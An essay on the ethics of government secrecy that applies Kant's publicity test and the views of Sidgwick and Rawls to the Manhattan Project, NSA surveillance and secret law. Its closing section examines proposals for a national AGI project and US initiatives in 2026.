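Luban's remedy was to expose more policies to real publicity. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), he connects publicity with the Enlightenment belief that ordinary citizens can think about politics without guidance. He contrasts this with an older view, going back to Plato, that governments need noble lies to keep their people loyal. Machiavelli similarly told princes that they had to lie to govern.

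Someone in the older tradition would object that real publicity lets ignorant people ruin wise policies. Luban replies, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that even if most people are foolish, it doesn't follow that their leaders are any wiser. Whether they are depends on how they get their positions. If the process picks leaders at random or tends to exclude wise people, officials have no reason to think their own ideas are better than the public's.

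John Stuart Mill thought that publicity did some good even when the public was badly informed. If people know they may have to explain themselves, then before acting they must decide what they would say. This is close to Kant's test, except that Mill has in mind an official who expects to be asked. The political theorist Jon Elster adds that an audience makes it embarrassing to argue openly from self-interest, so speakers appeal to principles instead. They then have to stay consistent with those principles, and some may come to believe what they say.

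The evidence for this is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union suggests that bringing them into public view may lead them to appeal to self-interest more. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that publishing the minutes of central bank meetings made experts who worried about their careers less willing to contradict a respected colleague who had already spoken. These are reasons to be careful about opening every meeting, but weaker reasons for hiding a policy's general aims, which a government can publish without publishing the discussion that produced them.

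Some readers of Kant think he cared about actual openness as well. Zinkin (2016) finds a duty not to keep one's maxims secret in his moral philosophy, and argues that people can deal with evil in an imperfect world by being open about their maxims. If she is right, an official who has only imagined announcing a maxim may still have neglected a duty. By contrast, Beade's *La publicidad como criterio de justicia* stresses the publicity principle's normative role as a standard for judging whether a ruler's decisions are legitimate. An outsider could apply that standard after a secret came out, however the ruler had justified the decision to himself at the time.

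### Sidgwick's hidden rules and Rawls's public ones

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick denied that a need for secrecy is a sign of wrongdoing. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by how much happiness they produced. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly.

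Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. If everybody lied, or nobody had children, the results would be terrible. But a society can safely announce that people may remain celibate if they wish, because most will want to marry anyway, whereas if it announced that they may lie whenever they like, their reluctance to lie would fade. Suppose a doctor tells a dying patient a comforting lie, and it does him good. On Sidgwick's reasoning, she may have acted rightly, but if all doctors announced that they did this, patients would stop believing their reassurances.

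Sidgwick thought that secrecy can make an action right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret, although he published it. Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism" to distinguish it from "Government House utilitarianism", in which an enlightened few use utilitarian principles that others do not. In the conspiratorial version, the few also conceal that they have kept everyone else from believing in those principles.

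Sidgwick thought this secrecy was necessary because most people were not enlightened utilitarians. Adrian Piper has argued that even enlightened utilitarians would find it useful, because nobody could rely on promises if everyone knew that others would break them whenever the utilitarian calculation favoured it. But Sidgwick's theory is dangerous when officials adopt it, because an official who can't defend her conduct in public can tell herself that the public isn't enlightened enough to hear the defence. Luban's doubts about how leaders get their positions also apply to her.

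John Rawls, the American political philosopher, took the opposite view. He wanted a society's principles of justice to be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. They must also be definite enough for people to follow, and people must be able to tell whether others are generally complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this last condition with littering. We can't watch everybody, but we can tell from the state of the streets roughly how many people litter.

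His defenders support this condition by arguing that citizens can't freely accept limits on their lives without knowing what those limits are. They add that citizens are more likely to support institutions they can see are just, which helps those institutions last. Sidgwick's hidden exceptions to the rule against lying would fail the condition, because they do good only as long as most people don't know about them.

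Rawls's condition applies to the basic principles of a society, so a government could meet it and still hide the names of its agents. His point about compliance also suggests a standard for secrecy systems. Citizens can't inspect every classified document, but they could know how often reviewers find that officials classified something improperly.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice doesn't always require such definite standards. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected everyone to "do his bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. A sincere effort was enough. One reply is that clear public standards matter more as the burden on people grows relative to the benefit. On that reasoning, a government would need clearer rules for secret detention than for an appeal to save fuel.

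People who judge actions or rules by their consequences need not follow Sidgwick. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, so he evaluates rules by their consequences, and he requires that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know and accept. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who had attacked him for this publicity requirement. He connects it mainly with Rawls, who traced it back to Kant.

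Kogelmann's *Secret Government* considers a stricter understanding of publicity than Kant's. Kant's test doesn't require people to disclose their real motives, but this one forbids officials to hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. A utilitarian official would violate it by defending a programme in terms of another moral theory, even if she had classified nothing.

### Why deep secrets fare worst

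When a secret is shallow, the government has often already announced something like the maxim behind it. People know that the police use undercover officers, for example, and the practice still works, which is evidence that it can survive publicity. Officials who keep a deep secret have no such evidence, because they have hidden the general policy along with the details. They may have hidden the policy because they expected people to object.

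The imaginary CIA plot shows how little a broader description helps. The agency can't announce that it is going to kill a particular prime minister. If it announced a policy of killing foreign leaders who threaten American interests, other governments would guard their leaders more closely and might adopt the same policy. Many Americans would also object, with good reason, that such killings are illegal. The agency could safely announce that it protects the country from foreign threats, but that description leaves out the killing, which is the part that affects someone's rights.

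The CDC's silence about a new virus is harder to judge. If the agency announced that it would say nothing about an outbreak until it understood the disease, people would no longer find its silence reassuring, and any rumour might start the panic it hoped to avoid. Still, they might reasonably accept a few days' delay while the agency checked its facts. They would have much more reason to object if the silence lasted for months and more people caught the disease.

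Some deep secrets could pass the test. Suppose a government is developing a vaccine against an enemy's biological weapon and hides the whole project so that the enemy won't change the weapon. Publicity would defeat the project, but only because the enemy would change the weapon, and the enemy has no justified objection to other people protecting themselves. If the government harms nobody in its research, the need for secrecy isn't a sign of injustice.

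A government can also announce that it sometimes hides the existence of its programmes, as the United States does in its rules for unacknowledged special access programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defends Glomar responses, which refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for them and there are checks on their use. Unlike Sidgwick's enlightened few, such a government doesn't conceal that it sometimes acts on secret grounds.

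But passing at that level is weak evidence about the hidden programmes. The same published rule could cover a vaccine project and a plan to experiment on prisoners. Officials would have to test each programme separately and describe it clearly enough for the people whose rights it affected to recognize what was happening to them.

### A thought experiment and a real process

An official can carry out Kant's test privately, but second-order publicity requires an actual public debate about the rules of secrecy. A policy can meet either standard without meeting the other.

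Suppose a police chief places officers in criminal gangs without any public law or rule that permits it. He sets careful limits, and most citizens would approve if they knew. His maxim might pass Kant's test, but his policy lacks second-order publicity because nobody has heard his reasons or had a chance to reject them. Now suppose a legislature openly debates and passes a law allowing "confidential measures" against foreign enemies, and officials use it to justify an assassination. They can cite a public rule, but the maxim of the assassination would still fail Kant's test.

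The two standards would be closer if states turned Kant's test into a legal procedure. Horn thinks the test would make full sense only in that form, and complains that Kant never says whether a legislator must announce a law in advance and wait for people's reactions. Kant rejected rebellion and left citizens little beyond the freedom to criticize in writing. Under such a procedure, officials would have to answer real objections instead of imagining a public that agreed with them.

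Kant imagines a rational public, but a real public may be frightened, misinformed or indifferent to a minority. For example, citizens might openly approve rules that let the government secretly detain members of an unpopular religion. Officials who applied those rules would have second-order publicity, but they would still have to ask whether the detainees were justified in objecting.

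## What have past secret programmes and experiments shown?

The assassination plot and the hidden virus are invented examples, so we can easily say who knows about them. In real programmes, different people know different amounts and find out at different times. Enough evidence is available on four American programmes to trace who knew what and when.

### The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the project's leaders feared that Germany would speed up its own work and send spies and saboteurs if it learned of the project. They also wanted the weapon to come as a surprise. These were reasons to hide the project's existence as well as its methods.

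General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what he needed for his job. Most workers didn't know what their plant was making, and officials gave those at one plant a plausible but false explanation. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to make their purpose hard to guess. Groves applied the same rule to members of Congress, which he could do as long as the project could use money Congress had already approved for army engineering.

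By early 1944 that money was no longer enough for the project, which needed at least $600 million for the next financial year. President Roosevelt told his officials to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told three leaders of the House about the weapon, its cost and its likely power. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven promised to help and to keep quiet.

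The money went into a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says she searched the floor debate records and found nobody questioning it. Senator Elmer Thomas, one of the seven, wrote in a memoir that he had never heard of fission before his briefing, so he was poorly equipped to challenge Bush about it. Speaker Sam Rayburn once saw a congressman who knew the secret talking to a reporter, and guessed from his guilty face that he had revealed it. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

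In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Robert Patterson (1945) reported that other members of Congress had heard about the project from their constituents, which was unsurprising because it employed 120,000 people. He warned of growing "restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the cost and the lack of information. Two weeks earlier, he had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He then declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

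Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who regularly inspected military sites for waste, was less patient. He threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel agreed not to object on the House floor after Stimson promised him a visit. In May 1945 he and four other congressmen spent two days at the Tennessee site and came back convinced that the government had spent the money well.

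Because Engel knew there was a secret, he could press officials about it, and he eventually had some success. But he was asking whether the army was wasting money. As long as nobody would tell him what the plants were for, he had no reason to ask whether the country should build a bomb that could destroy a city, or what it should do with one. Many members of Congress knew about a huge and expensive war project but not about an atomic bomb, so the problem of specification arises here too.

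Harry Truman was in much the same position. As a senator he led a committee on waste in war spending, and the War Department refused to let it visit the plant at Pasco, Washington. Nobody told him what the plant was for, even when he became vice president. He found out in April 1945, after Roosevelt died and he became president.

The press knew more than it printed. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium or several other elements. Military leaders had worried that such a request might do more harm than good, presumably because it would draw every editor's attention to the subject. Some newspapers still published hints, including several in Tennessee that repeated a general's remark about secret production of a weapon that might end the war.

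The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its figure from the number of leak investigations in the project's official history. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. If he is right, the secret was much shallower for well-connected people there than for voters elsewhere.

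The secrecy was also shallower for the Soviet government. By early 1943, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, Soviet officials were getting information from a laboratory in Berkeley, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later gave them much of the technical knowledge behind the bomb. The Americans found no evidence of German spying on the project. The secrecy may therefore have worked against Germany, the enemy that had prompted it, but it failed against the Soviet Union, an ally that soon became a rival.

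Secrecy may also have slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if researchers had been free to compare notes. Groves believed instead that his rule made people concentrate. Szilard's figure is one critic's guess, but James Franck, another physicist on the project, also thought secrecy had wasted talent and time, even though he conceded that the army had to be strict about it.

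Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later the government published a technical history by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Americans were astounded to learn of a secret operation comparable in size to their automobile industry. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) quotes Smyth's introduction, which places the "ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy" on its citizens. In an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth later recalled that even the people in charge of secrecy had favoured an official account, because they thought too many people had worked on the bomb for complete secrecy to be possible.

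In 1946, a year after the bomb was used, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act transferred the work to a civilian commission and set the first public rule for nuclear secrecy by defining which kinds of atomic information officials had to protect. The public learned of the bomb too late to have a say in its use on Hiroshima, so on Pozen's scale it was a deep secret from them, even though more than 100,000 people had helped to make it.

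### The National Reconnaissance Office, 1961–1992

Statecraft also reports the journalist Tim Weiner's theory that the "expediting production" line was the first "black budget", meaning secret spending under a harmless heading. The practice grew during the Cold War, when the government hid much of this spending in the Air Force's budget. The National Reconnaissance Office, which the Defense Department and the CIA set up in September 1961 to run US spy satellites, depended on such budgets. The government classified the office's name and existence and did not acknowledge it until September 1992.

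But the secret was deep for only part of those 31 years. In 1973 a Senate committee printed the office's name by mistake, and the *Washington Post* soon published an article about the office. In 1978 President Carter confirmed that the United States used satellites to photograph other countries. An interested citizen could then know what the satellites did and roughly who ran them, although officials still would not say that the office existed. The secret had become much shallower without any change in its classification.

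Admitting that the office existed still made a difference. In 1994 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee complained that they had not known the full cost, more than $300 million, of its new headquarters in Virginia. An official review found that the office had failed to follow the usual budgeting guidelines but had not intended to mislead Congress. In 1995 newspapers reported that the office was holding more than a billion dollars in unspent funds, and in 1996 its director and his deputy lost their jobs.

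The senators could question officials about the building at a public hearing, which would have been difficult before the government acknowledged that the office existed. But overseers who know that a programme exists may not know which part of it to ask about. The senators' committee had overseen the office since the 1970s and still failed to notice how much it was spending on a large building near a major airport.

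### Warrantless surveillance, 2001–2005

On 4 October 2001, George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a warrant. The agency could do so only if it suspected that one of the parties had links to terrorism. A 1978 statute required the government to get permission for such surveillance from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court). According to *Secret Law*, the administration apparently flouted criminal prohibitions on domestic spying, and relied on novel legal interpretations adopted in secret.

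At first only one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, assessed whether the programme was legal. That office's opinions bind the executive branch, and its lawyers normally check each other's work. New lawyers who joined in 2003 read Yoo's analysis and concluded that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis. In March 2004 the department refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after several senior officials prepared to resign.

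Pozen predicted something similar when he imagined a few Justice Department lawyers learning of the assassination plot. A few officials with a different job from the people running the surveillance were enough to change it, even though it was still completely hidden from the public.

Telling a few members of Congress had less effect. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney after a briefing in July 2003. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which was about the only protest he could make.

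The *New York Times* learned of the programme before the November 2004 presidential election. The administration argued that publishing the story would harm national security, and the paper held it for more than a year. It published on 16 December 2005, and Bush confirmed the main facts the next day. By then the programme had run for four years, and voters had re-elected him without knowing about it. For the public, it had been one of the deeper secrets, and the small group in Congress that knew of it could do too little to make it much shallower.

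In 2007 the administration put the surveillance under the FISA Court, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of it and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits. Bush's defenders could say that the public's representatives had come to agree with him. But the agency kept intercepting messages after the practice became front-page news, which weakens the argument that the policy could work only if nobody knew of it. Congress also attached conditions that Bush's 2001 programme had lacked, including court review of the agency's procedures.

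### The phone records: a public law with a secret meaning

Bush's 2001 order also let the NSA collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. Bush did not acknowledge this part of the programme in 2005. In May 2006 the FISA Court secretly approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a statute that Congress had debated, passed and renewed in public.

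Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain records if they were relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Goitein (2016) explains in *The New Era of Secret Law* that the court read this as permission to collect vast numbers of irrelevant records, as long as relevant ones were thought to be among them. Someone who had read the Act carefully would therefore have had good reason to believe that no such programme could be legal, whereas someone who had never read it would just have known nothing about the programme.

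A secret interpretation of a public rule is worse than a vague rule. A citizen who reads that officials may take "confidential measures" can at least see that she has learned very little. Section 215 appeared to set a definite limit, but the FISA Court's secret interpretation, which had the force of law, removed most of it. The rule officials followed at Time Two was therefore not the one citizens had approved at Time One. Second-order publicity has to cover authoritative interpretations of a rule as well as its text.

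Most people accept that a judge may issue a particular search warrant in secret. *Secret Law* uses this comparison to show what was different about the phone records, since hardly anyone would accept a secret doctrine about when the police may search. Its author, Jonathan Manes, judges a secret law by five features:

- how much it affects people outside the government;
- how novel and unforeseeable it is;
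- how much detail the government discloses about it;
- how long it stays secret;
- how deep the secret is.

The reading of Section 215 does badly on the first four. It affected almost anyone with a telephone, few lawyers would have predicted it, the government disclosed no useful detail about it, and it stayed secret for seven years.

It is less clear how deep the secret was. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of domestic calls, but officials would not confirm it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who had read the court's interpretation of the Patriot Act but could not reveal it, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law. After that, anyone who followed the debate knew there was a hidden interpretation. The secret had become shallow enough for people to search for it,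 as Scheppele's theory says they should be able to, but when the *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for documents about the interpretation, a judge let the government withhold them.

Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, argues that a legal system that hides its law from the public may not count as a legal system at all. That seems too strong for this case, since Americans still had a legal system in 2012. But she also points out that people can't challenge a use of power in court if they don't know about it. This was true of the phone records programme, whose legality ordinary courts considered only after the *Guardian* exposed it in June 2013, using documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden.

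The government's best reply was that Congress had known about the programme. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the administration prepared a classified description of the programme for members to read. But in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass on the letter telling other members about the description, and those who read it could not discuss it with their voters. Goitein thinks that legislators oversee less rigorously when their constituents can't see what they are doing, and that judges who hear only from the government are more likely to make mistakes. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the programme. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's secret interpretation of the law by renewing it, because many members and the public had been unaware of that interpretation.

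The secrecy also protected little. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

Once legislators could debate the actual rule, Congress rejected it. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215, left the records with the telephone companies, and required the government to request them by a specific term, such as a phone number. It also allowed the FISA Court to hear from outside lawyers in novel cases and required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the court's significant opinions, redacted or summarized where necessary.

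The 2015 reform dealt with only part of the problem. Goitein found that 25 to 30 significant FISA Court opinions and orders from before Snowden's disclosures were still classified in 2016. At least a fifth of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions from 1998 to 2013 were also classified. Between 2004 and 2014 the United States made 807 secret agreements with other countries, 42 per cent of all the international agreements it concluded. Some of these may be harmless, but people reading a published statute cannot tell whether a secret opinion has changed its meaning.

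### Do people accept closed doors if they hear the reasons?

Historical cases show how the public reacted to particular disclosures. Political scientists have also run experiments to test whether openness itself makes people accept a decision, varying how the decision was made and holding everything else constant.

The Swedish researchers Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam published an influential experiment in 2014. Participants read short descriptions of representatives making a decision at a school. In some versions the process was open, and in others the representatives met behind closed doors and only sometimes gave a careful explanation of their decision afterwards. Participants then judged how acceptable the procedure was.

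Openness could make participants more willing to accept the procedure. But they were usually just as willing when representatives met in private and explained themselves carefully afterwards. An open process did better only when participants read that the representatives had listened and given reasons, much as theorists of deliberation would wish. When the representatives bargained instead, openness apparently had no advantage over a good explanation later.

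This result seems to give Thompson only limited support. His condition concerns the reasons for keeping a decision secret, which the experiment didn't test, since the representatives explained the decision itself. The experiment also took place in a school, whereas officials in an intelligence agency may be unable to explain their decision even afterwards.

Later work suggests that the effect of openness is less dependable. In another experiment, De Fine Licht found that openness did less to increase acceptance, and could even reduce it, when a decision involved trading human life or well-being against money. People may prefer not to watch officials make such choices. In 2019, Esaiasson, Gilljam and two colleagues reported from a large number of experiments that fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but that whether they liked the result mattered far more.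 A government that expects the public to forgive its secrecy if things turn out well may therefore be right.

People also seem to be too impressed by secrets. In 2014 the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd published experiments in which Americans assessed information about foreign policy. Participants gave the same information more weight, and thought it was of higher quality, when they were told it was secret rather than public. They also thought better of decisions that rested on secret information. If this holds outside the laboratory, officials may gain trust by saying they can't reveal their evidence, a claim many Americans heard before the invasion of Iraq.

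Acceptance is poor evidence of legitimacy. A person can accept a decision because she is deferential, pleased with the outcome or mistaken about what happened. She might also reject a decision that her representatives made under fair and public rules. Honest and dishonest officials alike can use the experiments to learn what will calm people down.

We also learn almost nothing about deep secrecy from these experiments. Participants who read that a committee met behind closed doors know there was a meeting, so the secret is shallow. Researchers could hide a decision completely and reveal it later, but they would then be measuring the reaction to its exposure, because the people a secret affects have no opinion of it while it remains deep.

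### The secrets that never came out

Historians can study only the deep secrets that were eventually revealed, and the familiar claim that big secrets always leak is based on the ones that leaked. If a government had kept a hundred deep secrets and ten had come out, a historian could describe those ten in detail without learning how many others there were or whether they were better or worse.

The secrets that come out are probably not typical. A project with 120,000 employees and its own towns leaves far more evidence than a programme with twenty staff. Officials like to publicize successes, as the US government did days after Hiroshima, while leakers tend to expose what they think is wrong. Thomas Tamm, for example, would have had little reason to call a newspaper about a secret programme he considered lawful and sensible. The record may therefore be missing harmless programmes, failures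 nobody wanted to discuss, and abuses whose few witnesses all approved of them.

These gaps could bias the evidence in either direction. Scandals may be overrepresented because successes stay hidden, or the worst abuses may be missing because officials try hardest to hide them. Pozen's reasons for expecting deep secrecy to produce bad policy may be sound, but a handful of exposed cases can't show how often it does.

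A disclosed programme may still be hiding something else. The Smyth report described the Manhattan Project to the public in August 1945. Doctors working for the project had begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium four months earlier, but the public did not hear about that until the 1970s.

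## What would a secret national AGI project be, and does one exist?

A national AGI project is a programme that a government runs or directs to build AGI. Private development doesn't count, even if the government regulates it closely. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, though some people who invoke it want its speed and budget, while others want its security. A government could copy all of these without hiding the programme's existence.

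### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't necessarily expect the government to nationalize the laboratories. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring and would find it harder to leave their jobs.

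Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He thinks superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, will at first be the most powerful military weapon. One of his reasons for the project is that democratic governments control their armed forces, so they shouldn't leave such a weapon to a company's chief executive.

He wants tight security for the model weights and research methods, but he doesn't want to hide the project from Congress. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and says the country probably shouldn't repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also thinks democracies might pool their resources under something like the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact between Churchill and Roosevelt on nuclear weapons, but he doesn't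 say whether the new pact should also be secret.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). According to MeriTalk, this was the top of its 32 recommendations. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI programmes a "DX" rating, which would give them priority for money and resources. Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation of AI.

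These recommendations are about speed and money and leave open how much of the wartime secrecy a new programme would copy. If Congress set it up through an ordinary public law, everyone could learn that it existed, but Congress funded the wartime project mostly without knowing it was doing so.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they recommend a new data centre with security built in from the start. They also want the project to support an offensive counterintelligence campaign to disrupt similar projects abroad. A government would presumably try to hide the details of such a campaign.

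One of their main objectives is partly secret. They want the project to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities", but they blacked out the words that explain what these would do. They randomized the length of the redactions so that readers couldn't guess the missing words from the size of the gaps. Readers of the public version therefore know that the project would have a concealed purpose, and roughly what kind. That makes the secret fairly shallow, though readers still know too little to judge whether they would approve of the purpose.

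In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government has brought all AGI development under its direct control, but takes no position on whether this would be a good idea. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By reserving the necessary computing power for its own project, the government could in effect stop companies from training the most advanced models. But she notes that people dispute whether this use of the Act is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

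Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, several of which concern who inside the project would learn about a danger. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative.

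### The theft of model weights

These writers mainly favor government control because another state might steal the model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks this danger alone justifies a national project. He argues that without better security, China could steal both the weights and the methods, and the United States would lose any lead it had. Safety precautions might also be wasted. If an American laboratory delayed a model to test it, a foreign government with a stolen copy could skip the tests.

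The government could vet staff, guard data centres and share intelligence about foreign spies better than a company could. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

Harris and Harris make the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders also told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most of these insiders are anonymous, so their claims are hard to check. The public cases that the two list are less dramatic. In one, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. In another, Chinese hackers sent fraudulent emails to OpenAI employees. These cases show that the threat is real, but neither involved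 a known theft of model weights.

It is also uncertain how well a national project would solve the problem. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could be secretly designed for spying or sabotage. The government would need years to replace the suppliers. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security.

The danger of theft is a good reason to secure the weights and conceal how the project protects them. It is a weaker reason to hide the whole project, since the government could admit to having a model without letting anyone copy it. Aschenbrenner also worries that adversaries might sabotage or attack the data centres, which gives the government more reason to hide their locations, although very large buildings would be difficult to hide for long.

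### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the United States needs to lead in AGI but reject the secret, military model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. If the country starts a large national programme, they want it to resemble Apollo, which was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses, rather than the Manhattan Project, whose single aim was to build a bomb. They estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 per cent of American economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

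Chessen and Martell first argue that people won't use AI they don't trust, and they can think of no better way to arouse suspicion than to develop it secretly under military control. They compare it with nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared invisible radiation. The comparison supports only part of their argument. It suggests that a military origin can damage a technology's reputation, but openness might not have made people less afraid of radiation.

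They also argue that a Manhattan-style race might favour China, which is very good at building power stations and other large infrastructure. They think attempts to keep knowledge of AGI secret will probably fail, because the underlying techniques have spread around the world since 2017. Aschenbrenner disagrees because, he says, companies no longer publish their most important algorithms as they did a few years earlier, so there is still something worth protecting. Hiding research methods therefore makes sense only to the extent that rivals don't already know them and couldn't quickly work them out.

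Chessen and Martell don't want to publish everything, however. They describe expensive models as critical national assets that need protection from theft, so even an Apollo-style programme might keep its weights secret, though its existence, goals and much of its research would be public.

### Bostrom's open investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from deploying an unsafe model, but it would promise not to nationalize them. In one version, a single American company, which he calls "AGI Corp", sells shares even to rival powers, perhaps capped at 20 per cent for each country.

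Bostrom hopes a rival government with a stake in the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also want to protect their investment, which would make it harder for the American government to seize the company. He thinks this would divide power between the company and the government, whereas a national project might concentrate it in the security services.

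Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a purely American project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent from ownership and influence. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans had equal stakes and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92 for the world's share ownership.

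The difference isn't large, and both arrangements are extremely unequal. The calculation also treats shares and votes as the same kind of thing. A poor American can help vote out a government that runs an AGI project, but may be unable to buy enough shares to influence a company. Bostrom could reply that most people in the world would have neither a share nor a vote in an American project, and that even Americans would have little control over one that officials hid from them.

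The word "open" in the model's name refers to investment, not to public access to the company's research. Bostrom expects a company to be more transparent than a project run by the security services, but he acknowledges that listed companies have to disclose information that may help their competitors. He suggests that regulators could waive some of the disclosure rules, or that the company could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose less. People could then own part of the company that built AGI while knowing very little about its models.

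### What the government was doing in December 2026

By the end of 2026, the US government had several AI initiatives, some with names that suggest a secret project. The words "super intelligence" in those names come from Trump's order renaming artificial intelligence.

The Genesis Mission is the one that sounds most like a research project. It aims to use AI to speed up discoveries in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing, according to a White House statement relayed in Russian by 1news.az's *Белый дом*. The government has announced more than $5 billion for it, about a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell think a modern Manhattan Project would cost in a single year. Using AI for research is also different from trying to build AGI.

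On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would effectively police themselves. The framework involves outside safety audits and stronger internal controls, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, and the companies keep control of their models.

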